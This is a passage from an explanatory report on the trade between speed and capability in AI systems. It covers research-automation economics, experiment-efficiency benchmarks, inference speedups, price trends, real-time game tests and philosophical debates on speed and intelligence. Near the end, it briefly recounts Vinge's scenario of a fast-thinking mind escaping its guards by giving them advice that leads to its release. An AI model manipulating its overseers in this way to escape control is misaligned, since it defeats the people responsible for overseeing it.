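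They then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The price of a unit of compute had fallen, but the price of a near-frontier experiment had risen faster than wages because the largest models had grown so much. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

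The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. They contain only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. As a better test, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

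### A loop from algorithms to researchers and back

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a production function. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. With training compute held fixed, the loop sustains its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (research gain per unit of capability) × (capability gain per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

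They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch index and put the last factor at 6.5. The loop therefore needs each extra point to raise research productivity by about 15%.

The current productivity gain per point seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was still doubtful. Anthropic's staff have since said that Claude makes them about four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

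But the comparison depends heavily on the return to research. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and research effort still only triples, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% would exceed it. The 9% is also an average over a period in which the benefit was probably rising.

The model's usual version multiplies algorithmic efficiency A by training compute T to get capability. An appendix considers an extreme form of the scale-dependent gains found by Gundlach's group:

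C = min(A, T) × T.

If compute (T) is 100, improving algorithms (A) from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A further, to 1,000, adds nothing. But if the laboratory then doubles its compute to 200, capability rises to 40,000, because some of the unused improvement in algorithms becomes useful. If capability worked this way, automated researchers on fixed hardware would soon produce algorithms that nobody could exploit.

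Cunningham and colleagues don't think this has to happen. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because laboratories kept scaling up and rewarded such discoveries. If compute were fixed, researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do.

### How well AI systems use experiments

More efficient experiments are central to Forethought's case, and researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems choose experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the programs. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent, and the best human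 attempt at each task served as the baseline.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so on average it needed less than half the chip time to reach a given score. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores, regardless of chip time, doubled every 14.6 months both before and after that date. The recent jump is therefore more in speed, measured in chip hours, than in level.

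In the production function, this skill multiplies K. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the weights are equal, researchers who get 2.3 times as much from each chip hour raise the maximum pace from 2× to 4.6×. That supports Forethought's argument, provided the skill carries over to real laboratories. The tasks needed only one chip and had clear scores, usually available within ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, but with so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

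To test whether thinking can replace compute, they also made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments. This raised its efficiency 1.38-fold and cost 53% more, but the confidence interval includes no improvement. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human submissions, so the tasks may not have required invention.

In July 2026, METR compared people and AI agents by cost. It defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun and estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% cut in training time.

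METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 for model use and chip time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and the other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%. The horizons are uncertain because they depend on how much a 1% gain costs people. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if that cost is $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if it is $10,000. These models are also no longer the best. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 was almost three times as efficient as Opus 4.8.

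Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, but METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have helped much, since the agents' progress flattened as they spent more. The agents mostly adjusted settings. One human contributor also told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". That is plausible for a model that trains in under two minutes. But when a change shows its value only in a very large model, a single test can cost millions of dollars, so compute is much more likely to be the limit.

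AI systems that do research also run on chips, which strengthens Brundage's link between hardware and algorithmic progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If researchers and experiments have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, doubling the number of chips with a fixed human staff makes progress 1.33 times as fast. If AI does all the research, twice the chips can run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments, so progress is twice as fast at any elasticity.

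### AI that improves chips and their code

Software can also make better use of hardware. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best, found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%. DeepMind reported that the routine behind this saving ran 23% faster, which implies it had taken only about 5% of the training time. In METR's test, GPT-5.5 rewrote the code that feeds data to the chips, for an estimated gain of 0.4%.

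Better code can raise a chip's utilisation to 100% at most, so better chip designs have more room to improve performance. Google has used a system called AlphaChip to arrange components on several generations of its AI chips, and reports roughly 3–6% less wiring than in its engineers' layouts. Shorter wires can save power and time, but the figure doesn't measure how much faster the chips run. Researchers can use a faster routine in their next experiment, while a better chip design helps them only after a manufacturer has built the chips, which can take years.

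## The trade between speed and level in AI systems in use

Users of a finished model face the same choice between a quicker reply and a better one, though the provider often makes it for them.

Leaving aside any queue, the user's wait is

response time = reading the prompt + (tokens written × time per token) + waiting for tools.

Tools are programs that the model calls, such as a web search or a set of software tests.

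Reading is quick because the model handles all the prompt's tokens in parallel. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, a 10,000-token prompt takes about 1.6 × 10^14 operations, or 0.4 seconds at 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Memory bandwidth limits writing to one token every 4.7 milliseconds, so 10,000 tokens of output take 47 seconds. An agent sends its growing record of work back to the model at every step, so providers store the results of the first reading and charge less for text they have already processed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens of new input but only $0.40 for stored input, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). (Artificial Analysis is a company that measures the quality, price and speed of models.)

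Most of the wait comes from writing and from tools. Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens, most of them reasoning, at 50 a second, so the reply takes 400 seconds. On a chip that produces tokens four times as fast, the user gets the same reply in 100 seconds, or the model writes 80,000 tokens in the same 400. The longer reasoning raises the level of performance only on some problems. If the 20,000-token reply also needs 200 seconds of tool use, the faster chip cuts the total from 600 seconds to 300, so writing four times as fast only halves the wait.

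### Faster replies from the same model

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation without changing what the model is likely to write. It works because a large model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to generate one.

1. A small "draft" model writes a few tokens, say four, one after another.
2. The large model reads all four in one pass and works out the probability it would have given to each.
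3. The program goes through the four in order. It accepts a token outright if the large model gives it at least as high a probability (p) as the draft model did (q). Otherwise it accepts the token with probability p/q.
4. At the first rejection, the program discards the remaining guesses. It draws a replacement from the tokens that the large model rates higher than the draft model does, in proportion to the difference. If all four pass, the large model's pass also supplies a fifth token.

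The rule in the last two steps preserves the large model's probabilities. Suppose the large model would write "cat" or "dog" with a probability of 50% each, but the draft model proposes "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20% of the time. The program accepts 62.5% of the "cat" proposals, so it writes "cat" 50% of the time overall. It replaces the rejected "cat" proposals, which make up 30% of all cases, with "dog". It also accepts every "dog" proposal, which brings "dog" to 50%.

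If each guess passes with probability a and the draft model writes k tokens, one pass of the large model yields an average of

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. With four guesses and an 80% chance for each, that is 3.4 tokens. If each draft token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, the program writes 2.8 times as fast as before. If only half the guesses pass, the gain falls to 1.6×. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023), who were among the first to publish the method, measured gains of roughly two to three times on a model with 11 billion parameters. NVIDIA's multi-token prediction works on the same principle.

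Another approach is to build inference chips that don't have to fetch the parameters from main memory. Cerebras makes a chip from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 billion bytes of memory next to the arithmetic circuits and about 6,000 times the memory bandwidth of the chip in the earlier example. In 2024, the company reported 1,800 tokens a second for an 8-billion-parameter model, while the earlier chip could generate at most about 210 a second for one user. The gain in speed was about eightfold, far smaller than the gain in bandwidth, presumably because other delays dominate once fetching takes almost no time.

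On-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon. The first chips from Groq, another maker of inference hardware, hold 230 million bytes each, so a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters needs more than 300 of them. The provider has to keep all those chips busy to recover their cost.

### Sharing a chip among users

Batching many users makes each token cheaper but slows every reply, because the chip has to fetch every user's cache at each step. Suppose each cache is a billion bytes, and the chip rents for $3 an hour and runs the same 8-billion-parameter model.

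| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Time for a 20,000-token reply | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 min 40 s | $4.17 |
| 16 | 106 | 3 min 8 s | $0.49 |
| 48 | 53 | 6 min 16 s | $0.33 |

Moving from one user to sixteen almost doubles the wait and cuts the cost by 88%. Moving from sixteen to forty-eight doubles the wait again but cuts the remaining cost by only a third. The provider has to choose a balance between wait and cost, and customers differ in which they prefer. Speculative decoding also helps less when many users share a chip, because it checks guesses using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, and a busier chip has less of it.

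Some providers now sell the same model at more than one speed and price. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) describes a "fast mode" that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a similar mode, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and produces 52.8 tokens a second without it. Providers can offer such a mode by serving fewer users at once on each chip.

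Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so a 20,000-token reply costs 80 cents. If that reply normally takes 400 seconds, fast mode delivers it in as little as 160 seconds for $1.60. At that speed, the customer pays an extra 80 cents to save four minutes, or $12 per hour saved. That is cheap if a programmer would otherwise sit waiting, but pointless for a job that runs overnight. Agents gain less. In the three-hour computer tasks that Li and colleagues timed, agents spent 48–76% of each run waiting for the model, so a model that writes 2.5 times as fast would make those runs only 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast.

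### Smaller models and coarser numbers

A provider can also speed up replies by serving a smaller model, though this usually lowers the level of performance. Distillation reduces that loss. In its original form, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to every possible answer. These probabilities carry more information than the right answer alone because they also show which wrong answers are nearly right. Today's student language models more often train on text that the teacher generated.

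In January 2025, DeepSeek trained smaller existing models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. AIME is a school mathematics exam, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
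| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student uses nearly as many parameters per token as its teacher, R1, but needs much less memory because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. The 7-billion-parameter student needs about a fifth as much arithmetic per token as R1 and scores more than twenty points lower on both tests. Distillation still worked much better than the alternative DeepSeek tried, which was to train a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning instead of on R1's solutions. That model scored only 47% on the AIME.

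Coarser number formats can also lower the level of performance somewhat, because they introduce rounding errors. Suppose a group of parameters lies between −0.3 and 0.3. Eight bits allow 256 values about 0.0024 apart, while four bits allow only 16 values 0.04 apart, so the largest rounding error rises from about 0.001 to 0.02. A single parameter with a value of 3 would stretch the range tenfold and make the rounding errors much larger for all the others. Engineers therefore divide the parameters into small groups and give each group its own range.

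Storing a model's parameters as 4-bit numbers usually worsens its results only slightly if the conversion is done carefully. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2023) tested models with up to 176 billion parameters and found that, for a given amount of memory, a larger model in 4-bit numbers generally beat a smaller one in 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Going down to three bits usually made results worse. A provider that moves from 16 bits to four can therefore run the same model faster with slightly worse results, or use the freed memory for a model with up to four times as many parameters.

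### One model at five effort settings

Many current models let the user choose how much the model reasons. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports results for OpenAI's September 2026 model at five "effort" settings. The scores are from Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and office work.

| Effort | Score | Minutes per task | Tokens for the whole index | Tokens per second |
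|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 million | 49 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 million | 46 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 million | 48 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 million | 47 |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 million | 45 |

The model generates tokens at nearly the same rate at every effort level, so higher effort takes longer almost entirely because it produces more tokens. Moving from low to medium effort adds 3.5 minutes and nine points, while moving from high to maximum adds 11.2 minutes and only two points. For a user at a keyboard, the wait before the answer begins may matter more than the total time. That wait is three seconds at low effort and more than three minutes at maximum.

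The times don't include tool use. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines time per task as the number of output tokens divided by the output speed, so a real job with slow tools takes longer. Under this definition, a slower service increases the time per task. In another set of measurements by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort wrote 39 tokens a second instead of 45. Its time per task rose to 22.2 minutes, while its score and token count stayed the same.

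The highest reasoning setting doesn't always give the best results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 89.8% at its third setting and 88.4% at its much more expensive fifth setting on Vibe Code Bench, a programming test. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports 50 points at the second-highest setting and 49 at the highest. Differences of a point or so could easily be chance, but the extra reasoning produced no visible gain in either case.

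### The price of a fixed level

Price is a useful measure of what providers have done with their gains, because it reflects both the number of tokens and the cost of producing each one. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a test by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time. They then fitted

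log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × log(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t,

where s is the share of questions the model got right and t is time in years. The second term allows for the fact that better models cost more, so β₂ shows how fast the price of a given score changed. A value of −1.67, for example, would mean that the price fell by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

The main results cover only the best-value models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

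| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after removing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| Practice AIME problems | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7× | 0.7–32× | – | – |

Gundlach and colleagues put the fall in price at 5–10× a year. The estimate for software repairs uses only 13 data points, and its interval is so wide that the price might not have fallen at all.

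One estimate of the contribution of algorithms uses the prices of open-weight models, which any company can download and serve. Competition should keep these prices close to the cost of running the models, so a falling price mostly reflects falling costs rather than shrinking profit margins. Dividing the annual fall in these prices by the fall in hardware prices, about 30% a year (1.43×), leaves about 3× a year for algorithms.

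"Algorithms" is a broad label for that remainder, which includes better training data, distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and anything else that lowers a provider's costs, such as better batching. The result also depends on selecting the best-value models. Across all open-weight models with GPQA Diamond scores, the price of a given score fell by only 1.2× a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. The prices come from the cheapest provider, which may be slow, so the data can't show whether replies became quicker.

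On GPQA Diamond, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models and by a factor of 1.7 a year for the lowest-scoring group. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may have helped strong models more than weak ones.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by 3× to 18× a year, depending on the test. This can happen even while the price of inference falls. If the price falls tenfold but the next record takes a hundred times as much inference, that record costs ten times as much as the last one. In an extreme case, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on the reasoning test ARC-AGI in December 2024. The upward direction is clear, but the range is imprecise because only seven models ever held the record on GPQA Diamond and only five on each of the other tests.

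Users therefore paid for some of the rise in level. When Gundlach and colleagues held price constant, scores on GPQA Diamond among the best-value models improved only about half as fast. Most of the improvement on the mathematics and software tests remained.

### Quicker or better in late 2026

The newest measurements show providers using the gain to increase both speed and level. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* for November 2026 gives the figures for the three newer models below, all at maximum effort.

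| Model | Released | Score | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57 | 19.2 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 57 | 10.0 | $1.01 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 62 | 14.1 | $4.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 65 | 41.5 | $26.54 |

Eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's cheaper model matched its score in about half the time and at a sixth of the cost. The two models still differed in some ways, though. On its separate index of coding agents, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, largely because it more often left key facts out of its answers.

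GPT-6.2 Astra scores five points higher than its predecessor and takes 27% less time, so the gain went partly to level and partly to speed. It also costs less, partly because token prices fell, but lower prices don't explain the time saved. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says both models get better results with fewer output tokens.

The advertised saving with the new Astra may not hold at maximum effort, though the evidence comes from a single prompt and is weak. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, asked each model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At high effort, the drawing cost 11.55 cents with the new Astra and 18.37 cents with the old one. At maximum effort, it cost 88.71 cents with the new one and 63.21 cents with the old, which at the two models' output prices is about 22,000 and 12,600 tokens respectively.

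OpenAI had also improved speed and level together in its previous generation. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These times come from OpenAI's simulations. On coding-agent tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol. Each token cost 2.5 times as much, so the total cost fell much less than the number of tokens.

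Anthropic has put more of its gains into level. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, running the full Intelligence Index on the model cost $9,940, twice as much as on Claude Opus 4.8, for a score 5.7% higher, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 scored four points higher than Fable 5 and cost 20% more per task, even though Anthropic had cut the price of stored input by 75%.

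Anthropic cut token prices by 20% with Fable 5.2, and Franzen reports that its standard mode writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1. Yet at its top setting, Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task, up from $10.85 for Fable 5.1, and scores 65, up from 50. It probably also takes longer per task, at 41.5 minutes compared with just under half an hour for Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.1 time is an estimate based on a speed of 62 tokens a second and about twice as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra wrote on the index. The two Fable models took slightly different versions of the index, so the comparison is rough.

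The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 can appear as a higher level or a lower price, depending on the setting a tester picks. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 takes more than 36 minutes and costs $2.03 per task, compared with 24 minutes and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. At its third and fourth settings, however, Opus 5 scores higher than Opus 4.8 and costs less.

Comparisons over longer periods are harder because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests in its index in September and again afterwards. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task in late September, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), and $6.24 in November. Its token price hadn't changed, and the increase came from the changes to the tests.

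Within a single version of the index, a given level has become quicker and cheaper to reach, but the model with the highest level is by far the slowest of the four in the table. It scores three points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra but takes three times as long and costs almost seven times as much. The leading models GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 still write only 45 to 69 tokens a second in standard mode. Much faster models score far lower. K2 Horizon 375B, which Artificial Analysis lists as one of the two fastest, scores 18.

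Whether customers will keep paying for the extra minutes depends on their work. According to the argument by Fogelson and colleagues described earlier, better models keep their value for customers who want to hand over ever longer tasks, but not for those whose work stops benefiting above a certain level of performance. A company that uses a model to sort invoices, and already gets nearly all of them right, has no use for a higher level and can take every later gain as speed or a lower price.

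## Whether a faster system is a more intelligent one

Customers who pay double for fast mode get the same answers sooner, but few people would call the model more intelligent. Paying for longer reasoning often does get them better answers, and a faster chip can do that extra reasoning without making them wait longer. Philosophers and computer scientists were arguing about whether speed counts as intelligence long before companies sold either option.

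### The fast-thinking dog

The best-known argument against counting speed as intelligence comes from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and one that is better in some deeper way, which he found hard to describe, "strong superhumanity". Even a merely faster mind could be formidable. A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards does a year's thinking in about 32 seconds of their time, and Vinge expected such a prisoner to escape by giving the guards advice that led to it.

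Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, disputed forecasts that machines will quickly surpass people because chips keep getting faster. He argued that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also takes years of experience and training, and Walsh doubted that a higher clock speed could replace them. He accepted that faster computers help AI by letting researchers train on more data.

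The dog's performance curve, p(n), gives the share of chess problems it solves after n steps of thought. If p(n) stays at zero however large n gets, a faster brain lets the dog take those steps sooner, but it still solves no problems. Vinge allowed that a "cleverly rewired" dog mind might do better at high speed, but rewiring changes the curve.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replied that nobody has run the experiment. Trainers have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and people once considered unteachable have learned complex behaviour with better methods and more time. He suggested that a dog might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of lessons.

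If the fast dog can keep learning, p may change, just as a laboratory with a faster computer can train a better model. But the dog's way of learning still limits how far it gets, and ordinary dogs make no progress toward chess, even slowly, that anyone could extrapolate. Yampolskiy is right that the claim is untested, but that doesn't make his own guess likely.

Yampolskiy also pointed out that most intelligence tests are timed, so a faster system would get a higher score. But that doesn't settle what the tests ought to measure. On an untimed test, which Gonthier recommends, a system that gave the same answers sooner would not score higher. Yampolskiy's other example has the same weakness. An Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech, and speeding it up would solve the problem. But given a recording, enough memory and enough time, the slow chip could run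 the same program and produce the same transcript.

### Speed relative to the surroundings

In the speech example, the important quantity is the chip's speed relative to the speaker's. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) centres its analysis on this comparison. If an agent and its environment both run twice as fast, every exchange between them goes as before, and nobody could detect the change without an outside clock. People living in a simulated world on an ever-faster computer would notice only that the outside world had slowed down.

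If only the agent speeds up, it can think more about each observation, so its decisions should improve, although it gets less new information for each hour of thought. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information before each action but has less time to process it. Hutter expected both benefits to run out eventually, since there is a limit to what any agent can work out from a few facts or take in at once.

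Hutter also asked whether, if two programs always give the same output for the same input, the faster one is more intelligent. Anyone who says no must also say no when the difference in speed comes from a faster chip. He saw an awkward consequence for AI. If hardware had driven most of its progress and speed had nothing to do with intelligence, machines with human-level intelligence might still be far away. The evidence on training weakens that inference, because laboratories have mostly used faster hardware to produce different models rather than to run old ones faster.

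Hutter gave the main counterargument himself. Many AI programs are anytime algorithms, so a faster machine helps them make better decisions. The extreme case is AIXI, his theoretical agent, which would make the best possible decision in any situation if it had infinite computing power. He concluded that drawing a clear boundary between speed and intelligence is "non-trivial".

Whether a faster system is also a more intelligent one depends on the task. Perfect play at noughts and crosses is easy, so programs that have reached it can differ only in speed. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take an impractically large search, so a faster machine can keep finding better moves. An opponent who saw only the moves of Braun's chess program couldn't tell whether an improvement came from a faster chip or a better-trained network.

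In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers assumed that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so that an increase in speed "with no other relevant changes" isn't an increase in intelligence. For the purposes of his argument, he also proposed to judge intelligence wholly by behaviour. These two choices are easy to reconcile when a task has no deadline. But in a chess game with a clock, a faster machine makes better moves, and it isn't obvious whether better moves are a "relevant change".

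The assumption did let Chalmers separate runaway growth in speed from runaway growth in intelligence. Suppose AI systems as intelligent as people design the chips they run on, and each doubling of chip speed takes them two years of their own time. The first doubling takes two years by an ordinary clock, the next takes one year, then six months and so on, so speed would grow without limit within four years. This could happen without the designers becoming any more intelligent. Each generation of machines could also be more intelligent than the last but no faster. Chalmers noted that physical limits would stop either process, though perhaps only far beyond human ability.

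Nick Bostrom made a similar division in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarise. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds and is good at work that they can divide. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. The three would be good at different tasks at first, but Bostrom thought each could eventually lead to the others. For instance, a fast enough team of human-level researchers might invent a better kind of mind. The dog can't do that research at any speed. So speed can eventually make up for a lack of quality, but only in a mind already capable enough to improve itself or build something better.

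### Games that keep running

Most AI tests pause while the model thinks, so they can't show what happens when the environment keeps its own pace. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, warned that this can overrate slow planners. Their remedy is to charge for thinking time by moving the simulation forward after each decision by

frames = seconds of thinking × frames per second,

rounded up. At 30 frames per second, a decision that takes 2.5 seconds costs 75 frames, during which the agent stands still and the scene changes around it.

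*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with the world paused and with it moving, on 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning a live auction or buying a ticket before it sold out. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks with the world paused. When the world kept moving, Opus completed 14% and Gemini 24%. These drops are far too large to be chance, even with only 50 tasks.

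More reasoning helped all six models in the paused version. For example, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 42% to 58%. In real time, it lowered that model's success rate from 16% to 8%, although the difference is only four tasks.

Slowness can lower a system's score enough to reverse a ranking. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1 Sol with Jev, a "decision model" that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. The two played six games, including Snake, Tetris and a version of Mario, with progress scored from 0 to 100. Sol did better in five of the six when the games paused for each decision, but when the games kept running, Sol averaged 1.5 and Jev 13.5.

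| Model | Average response time | Average score, games running |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.0 s | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7.7 s | 2.4 |
| MiMo V2.6 Ultra Speed | 1.6 s | 6.0 |
| StartLux 27B | 0.82 s | 16.6 |
| Jev | 0.52 s | 13.5 |
| StartLux 4B | 0.28 s | 12.2 |
| JevK5 4B | 0.25 s | 7.4 |

In one game of Snake, the snake moved every 0.67 seconds and a model took 0.82 seconds to answer. It chose a safe turn, but the snake had already moved on, and the turn killed it. At that pace, a snake makes about 28 moves in Sol's average response time. (Sol ran only at medium effort, so a lower setting might have narrowed the gap.)

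Speed alone didn't guarantee a high score, though. The quickest model in the table scored less than half as much as StartLux 27B, and scores among the models that answered in under a second ranged from 1.7 to 16.6. In Tang's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 36% of the tasks in all three of its attempts, while Jev completed 8% despite answering in under a second. The results most likely differ because many web tasks give a model several seconds to decide, while a Snake game doesn't.

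An earlier test with the strategy game StarCraft shows the same balance. *Orak* (2025) reports that all three models won on the easy setting when the game paused while they decided what to do. When the game kept running, only GPT-4o still won every time. It took 27 seconds per step, compared with 20 for GPT-4o mini and 99 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the hard setting, all three scored zero in real time. According to *System1-Arena* (2026), Kang and colleagues (2025) also got better results in a fighting game and a trading simulation when they matched the model's size and numerical precision to the time available.

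The 27 people who played Tang's games completed 72% of them, against 32% for the best AI agent. They acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, people completed 7% and GPT-6 Astra completed 52%. Tang and colleagues think people needed more time to understand the unfamiliar rules. The agents were therefore quicker at reading instructions but slower at reacting, so it is hard to say who was faster overall.

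Some of the failures came from misjudging time. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash generated a note that it had ten seconds to move, then spent 12.5 seconds checking coordinates and lost its turn. Tang's group used an AI judge to classify 2,326 failures. It attributed 19% to reasoning for too long or too little, and another 13% to acting when the model should have waited or waiting when it should have acted. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) traces such errors to training in which the environment always waits for the agent, and proposes training agents under a running clock instead. If that works, a model could perform better in real time on the same chip by learning when to stop reasoning.

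A slow model can also improve a faster model's play by advising it between games. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures, test corrections in paused copies of the games and write instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with no help from Sol during play. The same instructions raised StartLux 4B from 12.2 to 25.1, though more than four-fifths of that gain came from one game. Sol's own score of 1.5 evidently didn't reflect its ability to give useful advice about these games.

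Whether Sol is the more intelligent player therefore depends on the definition of intelligence. Hutter favours defining it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that standard, speed counts only in environments that keep changing while the system computes. The dog argument is strongest for tasks with no time limit, such as proving a theorem, and weakest for tasks like driving a car.

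### A speed that can be bought

Carroll's level and speed factors describe differences among people. Each person has a usual pace, and nobody can copy a person's mind and run the copy twice as fast. A provider can do this with a model. The time a model spends writing, T, has two separate parts:

log T = log(tokens) + log(seconds per token).

The number of tokens depends on the model, the problem and the effort setting, while the time per token hardly depends on the problem. A person's speed isn't divided this way, and in the response-time formula for people, τ combines everything that makes one person quicker than another.

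Fast mode changes only the time per token, while the effort setting changes the number of tokens and usually the level of performance. *Exstill* (2026) cites results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When DeepSeek raised the effort setting from 25 to 100, the model wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens and its average on eight reasoning tests rose from 67.1% to 76.3%. On a service 2.5 times as fast, it would reach the higher score in about the time the lower setting originally took.

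This makes Carroll's method a risky way to look for speed factors among machines. If a researcher tested twenty models and found that the slower ones scored higher, the correlation could merely reflect which services companies have chosen to sell. It could reverse if providers moved their best models to the fastest chips, even though the models themselves hadn't changed, whereas a correlation among people can't change in that way.

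Level is easier to apply to AI than speed. A tester can find the difficulty at which a model goes from succeeding to failing, much as Carroll did with musical pitch, without comparing it to other models. The tester does have to keep the effort setting fixed or look for the one that gives the best results. Models at low effort, like people in a hurry, usually make more mistakes.

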